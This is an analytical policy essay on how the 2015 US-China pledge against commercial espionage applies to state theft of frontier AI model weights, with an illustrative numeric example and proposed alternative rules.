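Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million of its contract with Anthropic in a single year, that would have been about 0.25% of the $81 billion in annualized revenue that the company reported for October 2026. It seems unreasonable for such a small contract to make the product that brings in nearly all of Anthropic's other revenue a fair target for foreign spies.

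But the size of a contract is a poor measure of a model's military importance. If a developer gave the Pentagon a model for free, a Chinese general would still want to know what it could do, and he would be much less interested in a large contract for office software. The relevant facts are what the military does with the model and whether a spy needs the weights to understand it.

The American rule can allow a theft even if the company loses more than the spies gain. The 2022 order requires agencies to weigh the importance of the intelligence against privacy and civil liberties, but does not mention the victim's lost sales. A small contract could therefore justify stealing Gemini's weights if the military relied on Gemini to plan operations. It would not justify stealing the source code of Google's search engine, or reading advertising engineers' messages, unless these had security value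 of their own.

A contract that has nothing to do with AI models would justify even less spying. If a developer rented an office to the army, a spy might have a reason to look at the building's plans, but not to copy the developer's model weights.

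## Does treating AI as a security asset weaken the rule against commercial theft?

Treating frontier models as security assets weakens the 2015 pledge, because a government that steals one can more easily claim it wanted the model for national security. The models' abilities probably weaken the pledge more, since they would make that claim believable even without the security label. Security status also brings protection, and if that stops enough thefts, American developers could lose fewer models despite the weaker pledge.

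### What developers gain and what the pledge loses

In its article on unreleased models, The Cipher Brief argues that AI companies can't hold off a foreign state on their own and lists ways the government could help. Intelligence agencies would look for foreign operations against developers and give the companies classified briefings. The NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency would publish guidance on guarding internal models. The president would name AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector and put one federal agency in charge of supporting it. Export controls and stricter vetting of staff are part of the same approach.

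Treating AI as a security asset can also justify harsher penalties. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, recommended in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the Treasury ban investment in Chinese entities involved in state-sponsored "cyber-enabled intelligence collection or theft of intellectual property". Because this penalty would cover both kinds of spying, a thief could not escape it by claiming a military motive. But the United States would then be punishing security espionage, which it accepts as normal, and Beijing could do the same to American companies that help the NSA.

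The pledge is somewhat weaker because a government accused of stealing a model can defend itself with the same arguments used for protecting models. It could quote The Cipher Brief's warning that stolen models could strengthen China's military, and add that every state spies on military technology.

Some American officials go further and treat a commercial lead as a form of defence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American AI labs had to stay ahead because their lead was the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese officials could make the same argument for catching up. Even a theft meant to help Moonshot sell chatbots would then count as self-defence, and the pledge would not cover any theft.

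### An example with invented numbers

Suppose officials in several countries plan 100 thefts of frontier models, all at least partly to help their companies. The pledge helps in practice only against thefts for which officials have no believable security motive. Suppose fear of accusations and sanctions makes officials abandon half of those thefts but none of the others, and half of the thefts they attempt succeed.

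With 20 believable excuses, officials abandon 40 thefts and attempt 60, of which 30 succeed. The last column shows the lower success rate needed to keep completed thefts at 30 as the excuses become more common.

| Thefts with a believable security motive | Thefts the pledge covers in practice | Thefts officials abandon | Thefts they attempt | Success rate that keeps completed thefts at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
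| 20 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 50% |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 40% |
| 70 | 30 | 15 | 85 | 35% |
| 90 | 10 | 5 | 95 | 32% |

As the share of thefts with an excuse rises from 20% to 90%, the number the pledge deters falls from 40 to 5. If security stayed the same, completed thefts would rise from 30 to about 48. Developers could offset that increase by cutting the thieves' success rate from 50% to 32%. If they cut it to 10%, only nine or ten thefts would succeed, even though the pledge had almost stopped working.

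The result depends heavily on how well the pledge deterred theft before the excuses spread. If the pledge makes officials abandon only one in ten of the thefts it covers, completed thefts rise from 46 to about 50 as the excuses spread. Almost any real improvement in security would then outweigh the damage to the pledge.

The example overstates the effect of security status in one way, because the labels would cause only part of the rise from 20 to 90. Thieves could already cite cyber tests such as AISI's as an excuse. The example also understates the effect by treating the number of excuses as fixed. Officials who know the rule can create an excuse by giving the army a copy of the model before giving one to a company.

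### Can better security replace the rule?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for securing AI labs in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to decide the military balance between the United States and China, and thought the leading developers guarded their secrets far too lightly given those stakes. He worried about the theft of training methods as well as weights, and believed companies would need the government's help to keep out a determined state.

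If Aschenbrenner is right about the military stakes, every major power has a real security motive for stealing the best models, and the share in the example is close to 100%. A main-purpose rule would then excuse nearly every state theft. An any-purpose rule could still condemn a government that also meant to help its companies, but only if someone could prove that intent. His argument therefore implies that preventing theft depends almost entirely on securing the models and very little on governments' promises not to steal them.

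In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND's Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways of attacking a developer and set out five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker than the last. The highest level is for stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and they thought developers would need help from the national security community to reach it.

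These levels depend on the attacker's capability, not on his purpose, so they are compatible with a purpose-based rule. The same defences would stop a hacker working for Alibaba and one working for the Chinese army. But states are the hardest thieves to keep out, so the lower success rates in the example are difficult to achieve against the thieves the pledge concerns. Until developers achieve those rates, a promise that deters even a few state thefts has some value.

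In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang assume that rivals will gain access to each other's AI projects. They expect states to sabotage any project that threatens to give one country dominance, by covert cyber attacks or, if those fail, by striking data centres. They argue that fear of sabotage could stop any state from seeking dominance, and call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". This deterrence works only if states know what their rivals are building, so it depends on some successful spying.

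That is the strongest version of the reply that everyone spies on such assets, but it justifies less than an accused government might want. A Chinese agency could learn how close OpenAI was to a breakthrough, or damage a training run, without copying the weights, let alone giving them to Alibaba. Hendrycks and his colleagues also want to keep weights away from terrorists, and every stolen copy makes that harder. A ban on commercial theft could therefore survive in the world they describe. In practice, though, a developer that finds a hacker in its network may not be able to tell whether he came to watch, sabotage or copy.

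### How much theft did the 2015 pledge prevent?

The case for keeping the pledge is that it requires very little of the United States. Mitchell (2018), in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*, quotes Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's top cyber official, as saying that the pledge created "a measurable expectation of behavior" and that the United States "didn't give up anything to get that". Painter expected China to keep its word even if the trade dispute got worse, partly because it had agreed to similar language with other countries, including Japan and Australia. By his reasoning, the rule would be worth having even if it covered only ten thefts in a hundred.

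It is much harder to say how many thefts the pledge prevented. CNAS's *Careful What You Wish for* (2018) summarises the first part of a two-part 2018 article on the question by Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military. She found fewer Chinese intrusions since the pledge but thought that the threat had been "transformed, not diminished", and that factors other than American pressure had probably contributed to the decline.

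Burke mentions that Xi may have endorsed the pledge because it helped him root out corruption in the army and make Chinese hacking quieter, which he was already trying to do. Burke also mentions that Xi may have seen it as a personal commitment to Obama that ended when Trump took office. If the hackers became quieter, some of the apparent decline may only mean that victims noticed fewer break-ins.

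Kania mainly argues in *Careful what you wish for* (The Strategist, 2018) that China adapted to the pledge's wording. The word "knowingly" gave officials a reason to keep their distance from the hackers, and the phrase about competitive advantages let them target companies whenever they could plausibly cite a strategic or defence interest. She thought Beijing might cite American operations against Huawei and Petrobras as precedents. She found "fairly limited evidence" that China had obviously breached the pledge's exact terms.

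Two of her cases show how the adaptation worked. Boyusec was nominally a private company in Guangzhou but seems to have worked as a contractor for China's Ministry of State Security. In 2017, American prosecutors charged people connected with it over thefts from Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, a maker of satellite-positioning equipment. They stressed that the technology stolen from Trimble had no military applications. The purpose of the thefts looked commercial, but the Chinese state could deny its link to them.

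In the other case, known as Cloud Hopper, the hackers' purpose was harder to establish than their link to the state. A group called APT10 broke into companies that manage other companies' computer systems, which potentially gave it a way into thousands of networks. Such access is valuable for ordinary intelligence work, but the hackers also targeted industries favoured by China's five-year plan and in some cases seemed to be helping Chinese companies. The access could serve both intelligence and commercial purposes, as a stolen frontier model could.

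The Office of the US Trade Representative took a harsher view than Kania. In its 2018 investigation of China's technology practices, which helped justify tariffs, it claimed China had violated the pledge. Mitchell reports that the office's only specific example from after 2015 was an indictment of a Chinese technology company. Painter did not think the investigation had clearly established a violation, because the hackers might have been associated with the government without acting for it. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said "most people" thought the deal was holding.

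The investigation also quoted American intelligence agencies' judgement that Chinese state hackers were supporting scientific progress, military modernisation and economic development. That may well be true, but the judgement groups together purposes that an accuser has to separate under the pledge. By July 2018 the United States had not publicly given China formal notice of a breach. The American case became stronger that December, when prosecutors charged two members of APT10 and officials publicly accused China of breaking its commitment.

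Nobody can calculate a deterrence rate for the example from this record, although "half" looks optimistic. The pledge seems to have changed how Chinese hackers worked and which targets they could justify, perhaps more than it reduced the total amount of hacking. That matters for AI because an intelligence service that wanted a justifiable target used to have to leave Trimble alone and look for a company with some military relevance. It doesn't have to give up anything to go after a frontier model, because the most valuable commercial target already has a military use.

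### Three ways to keep part of the rule

Governments could replace the test of purpose with something easier to observe. They could ban transferring stolen models to companies, ban copying weights altogether, or treat models differently according to their abilities.

| Rule | What an accuser would have to prove | Easiest way to evade it | Would Washington accept it for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
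| Transfer ban | A company is using the stolen model and got it from a government | Distil the model first, or use it only inside the company | Probably, with exceptions for defence work |
| Weights ban | A government copied the weights | Steal training methods, or distil the public model | Probably not |
| Capability threshold | A government stole a model that was below the threshold | Dispute the test results | Perhaps, but its best models would lose protection |

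The test under **the transfer ban** is whether a stolen model is later used commercially. A government that stole a model could not let companies use it to compete, even if officials had originally wanted it only for their analysts. This would close the gap in the pledge that lets a security service steal a model for its own use and share it with companies six months later.

Proving that a government gave a stolen model to a company would be difficult but possible. A developer might recognise its model by entering a secret phrase on a competitor's service and getting a response that only its model would give. It would then have to show that the competitor got the model from a government rather than stealing it itself. This test would not help if the competitor used the model only for its own research. Officials could also publish the weights, which would benefit a whole industry without any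 company receiving a private copy.

Washington should find this ban the easiest to accept, since its intelligence chiefs already say they don't steal secrets to make American companies more competitive. But it would probably want the freedom to give a stolen Chinese model to a defence contractor. Beijing would claim the same exception, and it could cite the Pentagon's own list of Chinese military companies to argue that Alibaba and Tencent qualify. An exception would therefore have to depend on what the company did with the model rather than on which company it was.

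**The weights ban** would forbid states from copying the unpublished weights of a frontier model for any purpose. An accuser would no longer have to prove intent, only trace the theft to a government. That would still be difficult, especially if the government works through contractors like Boyusec.

Thieves could respond by taking something else, such as training methods, which is a concern Aschenbrenner raises. A rival with enough chips could use stolen methods to build an equivalent model. Distillation would also remain possible.

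The United States would probably refuse to be bound by the ban. The NSA copied Huawei's source code to look for weaknesses, and it would want to do the same with a Chinese model that could break into American networks. The ban would favour the United States in one respect, because American developers keep most of their weights secret while Chinese developers publish many of theirs. China would see this too, and would have little reason to sign.

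Under the capability threshold, governments would agree on a test, perhaps on a simulated network like AISI's, and treat models that passed it as security assets. Any state theft of a model that failed would count as commercial, whatever the thief claimed.

Test results are better evidence than guesses about officials' intentions, but nearly every frontier model would pass a serious cyber test, so the rule against commercial theft would protect only the models least worth stealing. The threshold would also need constant revision, because open-weight models can match the cyber abilities of closed ones within months. A government could instead give the most capable models the strongest protection, but that would amount to a weights ban for those models and would face the same objections from Washington.

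An agreed threshold would also be hard to negotiate. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Beijing naturally sees American proposals to restrict a capability as "a trap". At the two countries' 2024 talks on AI in Switzerland, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls.

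The US government has its own objections to shared rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September 2026 that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He seems unlikely to agree to let Chinese officials help decide which American models count as dangerous.

All three rules also need a way to establish the facts. The Business Times' *The tough AI questions looming over the Trump-Xi summit* points out that a compromise on distillation would require both countries to agree on which activities are improper and how to gather evidence and confirm violations. A deal on stolen weights would require the same kind of agreement, but developers would be reluctant to show Chinese investigators how their models and security systems work.

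The transfer ban looks the most useful of the three, but it would work better added to the pledge than replacing it. The two governments could keep the test of purpose and presume that a theft was commercial if the stolen model turned up in a company's products. The accused government would then have to explain the transfer. Both countries could continue to spy for their security, which neither is likely to give up, but officials could no longer justify giving a model to a software company just by citing a military use. The presumption would not help if the company hid its use of the model.

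### Did the US-China AI dialogue take up theft?

The results the two governments announced from their AI talks in autumn 2026 included nothing on theft, although The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* had listed the copying of American models among the main disputes before Xi visited Washington in September, alongside chips, regulation and military risks.

At that summit Trump and Xi established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using it. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, Xi said during the visit that the two countries should draw on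 each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. That position is unlikely to reassure American officials worried about stolen weights.

The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal with accidents and attacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a warning. A spy secretly copying a model does not fit either category, and the spy's government would be very unlikely to report the theft through the channel. The channel could become relevant later if someone used the stolen model in an attack.

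Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and keeping humans in command. Theft was not on his agenda as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne reports that he also said a current spying controversy around the American chipmaker Nvidia had not come up in the leaders' meeting.

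Officials may still have discussed model theft in private. American officials had complained to Chinese regulators about distillation in July. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Stan reports that the Trump administration has asked the G20 not to govern AI. G20 leaders could still repeat their 2015 promise against commercial theft without creating new AI rules.
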